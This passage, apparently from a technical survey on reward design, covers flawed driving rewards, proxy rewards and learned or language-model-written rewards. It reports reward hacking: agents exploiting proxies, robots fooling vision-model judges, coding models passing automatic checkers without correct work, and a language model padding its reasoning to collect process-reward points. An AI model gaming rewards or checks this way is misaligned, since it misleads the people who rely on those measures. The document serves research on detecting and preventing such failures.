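Language models trained on mathematics problems have a related difficulty, because rewarding only correct final answers tends to reduce the variety of ways a model attempts a problem. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that this loss of variety spread from problems the model could solve to those it could not.

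One method used a count bonus, which gave the model a larger reward for final answers it had rarely produced for a given mathematics problem. It counted final answers rather than whole solutions because long solutions almost never repeat word for word, while a problem usually attracts only a limited number of different answers. A second method penalised repeated answers within one batch of attempts. In tests on competition mathematics with Llama and Qwen models, both methods improved accuracy and preserved more variety.

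A bonus of this kind also rewards rare wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is w/√N. A correct answer that the model has given 100 times earns 1 + 0.1w, while a new wrong answer earns w, so the wrong answer earns more if w is above about 1.1. Even with a smaller w, when every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, only the bonus makes their rewards differ, and training favours the rarest mistake. This may lead the model to a new method, but the model could also earn the bonus by changing the last digit of its answer.

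One bonus in *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards perplexity, which is high when a model has assigned low probability to its own words. Another rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well an attempt will turn out. *CDE* reports a gain of about 3 percentage points on AIME competition problems over the same training without the bonuses. Random text also has high perplexity, so a model could collect the perplexity bonus by writing nonsense if that bonus were too large relative to the reward for a correct answer.

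## Published reward functions for self-driving cars, checked for errors

Most of the flaws described so far were found by watching a trained agent. Some can be found earlier, because anyone who has the formula can calculate whether a good drive earns a higher return than a bad one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

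"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all that its authors could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. It examines ten in detail, which required writing to those papers' authors because only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

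Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee such as policy invariance |
| Preference order | Of two drives, the one people consider worse has the higher return |
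| Risk tolerance | Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| Learnable loophole | A trained policy behaves badly in a way that raises its return |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent learned well |
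| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping terms, and another two arguably did. Some terms penalised the car for straying from the centre of its lane, changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead, and one rewarded it for overtaking. Each of these can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, gives the car a reason to stay beside an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the base reward or discussed policy invariance.

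### A crash, a parked car and a successful drive

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing three drives: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it crashes halfway there, and one where it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rank the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last, so a sound reward function should give the successful drive the highest return and the crash the lowest.

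One of the functions comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The reward for each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. The other terms are changes in collision damage (c), the share of the car on the pavement (s) and the share in the opposite lane (o), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

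Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km and a speed of 60 km/h. They also assumed that the crash destroys the car and leaves it entirely in the other lane. Without discounting, the returns are

successful drive: 1,000 + 0.05 × 60 = 1,003

crash halfway: 500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

parked car: 0

The crash therefore scores 501 points more than staying parked. Discounting doesn't reverse the order, since the crash still returns about 160 with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second.

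A successful drive scores highest, so an agent that could always drive safely would have no reason to crash. The function becomes a problem when driving safely means losing time or distance, because a crash lowers the return by little more than the number of metres left to travel. A car that crashes 10 metres before its destination gets a return of 991, only 12 less than a car that arrives.

Knox and colleagues could do the same calculation for nine of the ten functions. (In the tenth paper's simulator, a collision appeared to be impossible.)

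| Main terms | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the route (CARLA) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed, best at 5 m/s | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Speed along the lane, in a racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Speed, with lane and pavement penalties | 50 or 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Speed and overtaking | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
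| Matching a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Distance from other vehicles, target speed | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Time penalty, reward at the goal | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Time penalty | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the last function, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed. The formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure fits the paper's later results.)

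Seven of the nine functions give more reward for the crash than for staying parked. In six of these, the car earns most of its reward from speed or distance, and the collision penalty is too small to cancel what it has already earned. The function in the fourth row gives the car its speed in km/h as a reward ten times a second. At 60 km/h it earns 600 a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian. The function in the seventh row rewards keeping away from other vehicles and heavily penalises a parked car for missing its target speed.

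Lane-keeping terms did not cause these failures, because Knox and colleagues assumed that the car stayed in its lane until the crash. But some lane-keeping weights are badly out of proportion. The CARLA function penalizes moving fully into the opposite lane 100,000 times as heavily as wrecking the car.

The two functions that passed have no reward for speed or distance, and they come from the only two of the ten papers without shaping. Unlike the lane-keeping terms, progress is part of the task, but it is hard to decide how much to reward it. If reward is proportional to distance, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues would choose the car that sometimes declines for their own commutes.

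### How many crashes the reward permits

A function can rank the three drives correctly and still permit far too many crashes. Suppose the car succeeds with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

At any higher success rate, the agent earns more by driving.

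The function in the eighth row of the table, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, subtracts 0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds. It also subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Therefore

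p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

The agent gets more reward by driving even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. Knox and colleagues converted this into a distance by counting the successful trips per crash, p/(1 − p) ≈ 5.06, and adding half a trip for the crash itself. Each crossing is about 20 metres, so the threshold is 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision. The function in the last row, for driving among pedestrians, is the strictest of the nine, but its threshold is only 1.02 km.

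For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive between police-reported collisions. They took the distance for 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most, and divided it by 37 to account for drunk driving. Even these drivers would crash only about once every 2,000 km, and the strictest function permits crashes roughly 2,000 times as often. The comparison is meaningless for the racing game. It is also somewhat unfair to Isele and colleagues, because intersections are among the most dangerous parts of a journey and human averages include long stretches of open road, but the gap is large enough to allow for these differences.

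The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require 2,000 km per collision at the intersection. An untrained agent crashes often, so a penalty that large might teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues write that designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. They can also start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the agent improves, as long as they treat the early values as temporary shaping.

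### Driving rewards since 2025

Newer driving rewards have many of the same parts. The one in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up a reward for distance, a reward for speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty. A drive that ends in a crash scores lower than staying parked only if the crash penalty exceeds the total reward the car collected before the crash, so a penalty that is large enough on a short route may be too small on a long one.

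*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the reward terms in use, including a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would collect at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a lane-centre reward with safety rewards can leave a car stuck behind slow traffic, and describes effective reward design as an open problem.

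*CaRL* (2025) removes most of the terms and rewards its agent only for the share of the route it completes. A collision ends the episode, and breaking a rule such as the speed limit reduces the reward while it lasts. Earlier attempts with such simple rewards had worked only on roads without other traffic. *CaRL* found that the simple reward did better than a complex one once each training update used 1,024 examples instead of 256. The simple reward removes the need for lane-keeping hints, but it would fail the preference test, since a car that crashes halfway still earns about half the reward and a parked car earns nothing.

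### Rewards written by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose some terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights until the agent drove acceptably. This may explain why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published work, as the designers would have noticed and removed them. However, a reward adjusted this way may suit only the algorithm the designers were using.

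Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the habit directly by giving 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

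The available algorithms could all learn from the plain score, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water, meaning that the best policy under it scored worse than the best policy under the plain score. Most of these errors appeared only when the food and water were far apart, and 83% of the rewards were correct when they were close together.

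One participant judged being fed and not thirsty the best state and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being hungry and thirsty, the worst state, got −1. Under these values, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 on most steps by drinking, whereas a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Most participants also rated how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

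Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that suited one algorithm and failed with others. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, then trained three standard algorithms on every reward those participants had tried. For 15 of the 22, or 68%, a discarded reward kept the agent fed for at least four more steps per episode than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. That margin is small, so the 68% may include mild cases. In one severe case, the discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode and the submitted one for 0.2.

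A larger computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions showed the same problem. When Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the functions by score was almost unrelated to the old one (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). All these results come from one simple grid, where shaping was unnecessary. On a harder task, designers might have better reasons to shape, but mistakes would also be harder to spot.

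Booth and colleagues could find the incorrect rewards without training an agent, because a program can calculate the best policy directly on a grid this small. They could find the overfitted rewards only by training agents. Nobody can calculate the best policy for a car on a real road, so a check on paper has to compare a few imagined drives. Such a check can expose a bad trade-off between crashes and distance travelled, but it can't find an exploit that nobody has thought of.

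### More capable agents and sudden drops

If exploits take skill to find, more capable agents should find more of them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by training agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, or proxies, and scoring the agents on the true reward. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a related quantity instead of the goal, and some measured the right thing in only part of the environment.

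| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain network size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose merging one car slows 20 others from 30 to 28 metres per second. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 28. If it stops, the average speed is 20 × 30/21 ≈ 28.6, which is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

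Someone could have found this flaw by comparing the two cases by hand, but only after thinking of a car that refuses to merge. Results from small networks didn't reveal it either. In four of the nine settings, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, so a designer who had tested only smaller agents would have expected the larger ones to do well.

Pan and colleagues also increased capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks caused no reward hacking, but with one proxy, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell with longer training.

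Whether the insulin result counts as reward hacking depends on whose interests matter. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, so larger agents did worse on the "true" reward because they kept patients safer at greater expense. Excluding the insulin result, four of eight settings showed hacking.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported had at least one task where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

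More recent evidence from language models that write code is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold much like Pan and colleagues' sudden drops. In its coding environment, hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict, when probed directly, what the automatic checker would accept. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long coding tasks. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden test scores was smaller, though it never reached zero.

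These findings may be compatible. A weak model can fail hidden tests without exploiting anything, because it cannot write a correct program. Greater ability can therefore reduce these failures while making deliberate exploits easier.

### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on this observation. They start with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', under which nearly any shaping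 term makes a reward hackable.

The correlation fails on the slip road because human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for entering situations that are rare under the reference policy. It maximises

J̃(π) − λ√χ²

where J̃ is the proxy return. χ² measures how far the agent's time in each combination of state and action departs from the reference policy's. If the agent spends 10% of its time in a situation that takes up 0.1% of the reference policy's, χ² is at least about 10. They prove that a suitable λ is σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The better the proxy, the more freedom the agent gets.

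They tested this on versions of Pan and colleagues' tasks. In the insulin task, they made health the true reward and prioritized cost in the proxy. The table shows the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close to the reference | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
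| Proxy, with states and actions kept close | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone made traffic about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. Keeping the agent close to the reference policy prevented this and improved on the reference. For insulin dosing, comparing actions alone was not enough, because slightly low doses look harmless individually but gradually move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

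The method needs a reference policy that already behaves tolerably, and in the pandemic task it recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The figures are also for whichever of several penalty weights scored best on the true reward. Designers who have only the proxy could not choose the weight that way, and to use the formula for λ they would have to know how well their proxy correlates with a reward they cannot measure.

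## Dense rewards written or learned by language and vision models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the code of the simulated environment, and had it write several candidate reward functions. It trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policy with a separate fitness function that measured success at the task. It then added feedback on the best candidate to the prompt and requested a new batch. After a fixed number of rounds, it returned the highest-scoring reward function from any round.

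Ma and colleagues reported that these rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The program had the advantage of trying hundreds of candidates in a fast simulator, which few human designers would do.

The fitness function has the same role as the base reward. If a policy exploits a generated reward but fails at the task, its fitness is low and the program discards that reward. But this does not protect against errors in the fitness function itself. If the fitness function for the boat race had been the game's points, the search would have favoured rewards that taught the boat to circle in the lagoon.

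### Debugging a generated reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines why generated rewards fail and whether a language model can repair them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote reward functions for nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, and the researchers used PPO to train agents with these rewards. The most informative results come from a large version of DoorKey, the task with the key and locked door, and from KeyCorridor, a similar task with rooms along a corridor.

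Two kinds of failure recurred. In the first, which the researchers call reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for success. One reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves forward on two steps out of three and never stops collects a discounted total of 0.02 × (2/3)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.33, which is more than a goal reward of 1.

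In the second failure, the model misread the environment's code. For example, it mixed up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions and so rewarded the wrong one. In the third, which was rarer, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

The generated functions could keep a record of earlier events in an episode, so the model could avoid flooding by having them give a bonus only once. Unlike a bonus at every step, a one-time bonus doesn't reward delay, but it can still reward a pointless detour, such as fetching the key when the door is already open.

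To repair a reward function, the program trains an agent on it for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the model of possible reward hacking. If both numbers are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model then revises the reward function, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

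The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over about ten runs. The last three rows differ in the input the model received when it revised its code.

| Reward function | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Written by people | 100.0 | 29.2 |
| Generated once | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Revised after seeing scores | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revised after seeing scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
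| Revised after seeing scores, the list and the warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

In KeyCorridor, revisions based on scores alone did worse than a single attempt, so asking for another attempt was not enough. The fixed list of common mistakes accounts for most of the improvement there. Warnings about the particular run seem to add 10 to 16 points, but with so few runs this could be chance.

A stricter test gave the model the list and a full description of the environment's program from the start, and the second kind of failure disappeared. Revision raised Haiku's success rate from 79.2% on first attempts to 94.6% in DoorKey, but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% in KeyCorridor. For Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, revision raised the rate from 91.1% to 99.9% in DoorKey and from 84.2% to 99.9% in KeyCorridor. The test also included a third model, and none of the six changes across the three models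 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A small search in the style of *Eureka*, with the same number of episodes and calls to Haiku, did at least as well as the diagnostic method, reaching 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. Trying several candidates makes sense because the results depend heavily on which function the model writes. In DoorKey, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across repeated training runs on one generated function, compared with 47.5 points across different functions.

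Shaping didn't help in FourRooms or in a task with a strip of lava. Agents given only the sparse reward did better there than agents given generated rewards, whether or not those rewards had been revised.

The warnings could also do harm. Two of the robot running tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. In one task, a one-legged hopper ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for a hopper trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's ordinary reward. A detector for reward hacking, like the selection step in *Eureka*, depends on a trustworthy measure of success.

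### Estimated progress as a potential

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by walking in circles. Three recent systems use a language or vision model's estimate of progress as the potential.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write the potential as program code. (Despite the similar name, this is not a process reward model, which scores a language model's reasoning.) GPT-4o splits a robot task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object", then writes one function that recognises the current subtask and another, Φ, that measures overall progress. The robot's reward is

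γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

Robots trained this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time in two of the hardest tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. The comparison methods, including dense rewards written by experts and by a language model, stayed below 15%. Some of the advantage came from giving the policy information about its current subtask, as robots without this information learned more slowly.

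Zhang and colleagues also tried giving Φ itself as the reward at every step. The robots' total reward kept rising, but their success rate rose and then fell. Suppose Φ is 0.9 when a robot has nearly finished. If the robot stays there indefinitely, it earns 0.9 per step, or a discounted total of 90 at γ = 0.99. If Φ is used as a potential instead, the robot loses 0.009 per step, so the same estimate of progress no longer rewards it for stalling.

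*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Müller and Kudenko, gets its potential from camera images. A small vision-language model sees two images and a sentence describing the goal, and chooses the image that shows more progress. A second network learns a score r for each image so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)]

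For example, if an open drawer scores 1 and a closed one scores −1, the probability of preferring the open drawer is 0.88. The potential is 0.9/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the score, or about 0.66 for the open drawer and 0.24 for the closed one. It is always below 0.9, so reaching a goal worth 1 still gives a positive reward after subtracting the potential.

The vision models were often wrong. On four tasks with a simulated robot arm, one model was right 48% to 59% of the time, while always choosing the image in the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time. On three kitchen tasks, a different model was right 60% to 75% of the time.

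Even so, the potentials sped up learning compared with the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where accuracy was no better than chance. On the button-pressing task, the method also beat a human-written dense reward. When the researchers instead added the learned score directly to the sparse reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

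Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. As expected from policy invariance, the agents learned to do the task even when every answer was wrong, although such errors tended to slow them down at first.

The third system is for agents that act through text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a list of milestones for each task from its description and one successful expert run. A vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, used without further training, reads what the agent has done so far and picks the furthest milestone reached. That milestone's value, between 0 and 1, becomes the potential. The model picked the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and 70% in ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments.

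Zhao and colleagues trained three language models in both environments and compared the method with GRPO using only the final outcome. The method had higher success rates in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest gain from 66.4% to 74.7%. The potential may not explain the whole improvement, because the new method also assigned credit to each action separately, while the baseline gave every action in an episode the same credit. The baseline also had no information from an expert run.

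This system is designed to give up policy invariance. It uses γ in the shaping term but discounts later rewards by γρ, where ρ is less than 1, so the intermediate potentials don't cancel. Suppose γ is 1 and ρ is 0.9. One course of action reaches a milestone worth 0.5 immediately and then fails, for a return of 0.5. Another makes no visible progress until it completes the task at step 20, earning a reward of 1 and a gain in potential of 1. Its discounted return is only 2 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.27, so training would favour the course that fails, although a larger reward for success or a higher ρ could reverse this.

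### When a model also judges success

Müller and Kudenko describe their method as inherently resilient against reward hacking, a reasonable claim about errors in the potential. Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the theorem allows the potential to change during training, as it does here, and the program recalculates all stored shaping rewards after each change so that old and new potentials don't mix. The guarantee still requires a correct base reward, which the simulator provided in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

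A robot in a real kitchen has no such signal. If a model uses camera images to judge when the task is complete, its output becomes the base reward, and potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy earns the most of that reward. With potential-based shaping and no base reward, every policy would have the same return, as in the boat race. Designers who rely only on a model's progress estimates therefore have to use them directly as rewards.

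Such models make mistakes that a person would easily notice. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. It gave a robot 2 out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer, and 5 out of 5 for holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. When a model occasionally overrates a failure, as with the monkey, training can teach a policy to repeat that failure. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task learned to collect high rewards from a vision-language model without ever completing the assembly.

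Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, studied the problem on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. The robots started with random movements, and their only reward was a model's estimate of progress. They succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks with GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, and on 5 with Gemini. Most failures with these models were reward hacking, in which the robot raised the estimate without completing the task. The models often gave credit when an object was only near its target or lined up with it.

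Schroeder and colleagues trained a model, SOLE-R1, to estimate a robot's progress on a task, and used its estimates directly as rewards. Robots trained this way reached 50% success on 24 tasks. To teach the model what failure looks like, the researchers added random movements to simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards. A version trained mainly on expert recordings was much easier to exploit, presumably because its training data contained few near misses. The researchers warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors.

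### Opening the wrong drawer

A robot can exploit a success model even while it gets better at the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* with a robot arm that could already occasionally open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained it further on that task with rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer was open.

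The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm succeeded and the percentage in which it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on a real arm for 120 trials per row.

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
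| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with corrected images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training on Robometer raised the arm's success rate, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer much more often, nearly three times as often on the real robot. Measuring only success would have missed this. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect in simulation.

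A test of Robometer's accuracy could also have missed the problem. Robometer scores a random success by the starting policy above a random failure by the same policy 85% of the time, but most of those failures are easy to recognise because the arm accomplishes little. When the arm fails by opening the upper drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

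They explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The probability of an episode τ changes from π₀(τ) to an amount proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training holds the policy back. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all episodes together 0.32. Successes were thus 0.32 above the average and wrong drawers 0.29 above it, so the formula predicts that both will become more common at nearly the same relative rate. Wrong drawers don't have to score higher than successes for training to encourage them.

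Designers can use the same reasoning to spot problems before training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a task where the arm had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position and could stack the wrong one instead of the right one, so they compared the scores for those two outcomes. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the mistake in one of three arrangements. After training, the arm stacked the wrong cube 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and never in the other two.

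Their repair, shown in the last row of the table, changes the images that Robometer receives. After each episode, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and redraws the frames. The upper drawer, which was already partly open, then looks untouched, so pulling it further open earns little reward. This works only for training in simulation. Using Robometer's score as a potential would also prevent the arm from gaining by opening the wrong drawer, but only with a correct base reward for opening the right one. Robometer's own success test can't supply that reward. In one set of drawer episodes, it accepted 89% of those in which the arm opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of the successful ones.

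To run the warning test, someone has to label the starting policy's episodes as successes, wrong-object failures or other failures. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 episodes for this, compared with 5,040 in a single training run, so on a real robot a person could label them by watching the videos.

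## Step-by-step rewards for language-model reasoning

A language model may write several thousand words of reasoning before it answers a hard mathematics problem, yet its reward usually depends only on the answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward is zero until the solution ends, and then typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

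Rewarding only the final answer makes credit assignment difficult. A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets a reward of 0, so training discourages all ten steps. Training also encourages useless calculations when they appear in a solution that reaches the right answer, because the whole solution gets a reward of 1. A process reward model (PRM) is a second network that scores each step, so the language model receives rewards throughout the solution.

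### How a process reward model learns

To train a PRM, researchers need solutions with each step marked right or wrong. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had people do the marking and published the results as a dataset called PRM800K. The PRM reads a solution up to a given step and puts out r, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Training reduces the error

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

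where y is 1 for a step marked correct and 0 for one marked wrong. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the error if the step is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong.

Human marking is expensive, so many researchers generate the marks automatically. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model complete each solution eight times from the end of every step. They marked a step correct if any of its eight completions reached the right answer. This test can mark wrong steps correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83. Yang and colleagues cite research that found automatic marks were often worse than human ones.

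Process reward models (PRMs) are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their PRM on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, using 1,024 solutions to each problem from one 7-billion-parameter model. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer the PRM rated highest 62.6%. But the model that wrote those solutions had never trained on the PRM's scores, whereas in reinforcement learning the model changes its writing to raise them.

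### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to use the scores is to add them to the reward for the answer:

training reward = C + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, K is the number of steps, and α is a weight.

A step can earn reward for being correct even if it is useless. Suppose α is 1. Five good steps with scores of 0.9 earn 4.5, and the right answer brings the total to 5.5. Twenty trivial steps with the same scores, such as "12 is an even number", earn 18, even if the model never answers the question. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, so late steps count as much as early ones, and the model can keep adding steps until it reaches its length limit.

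Reducing α helps only a little. The twenty trivial steps earn more reward than the honest solution whenever α is above about 0.074, and 200 trivial steps do so whenever α is above about 0.006. The PRM's score is a known-attribute term that adds reward at every step. Although correct solutions consist of correct steps, a long series of correct steps may not solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO. Its solutions grew much longer, with many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later it wrote "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The total return was 146.42, which would take more than 140 steps. The PRM rated the later steps as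 poor, but even a score of 0.12 adds more to the return than stopping does.

### Clipping and differencing

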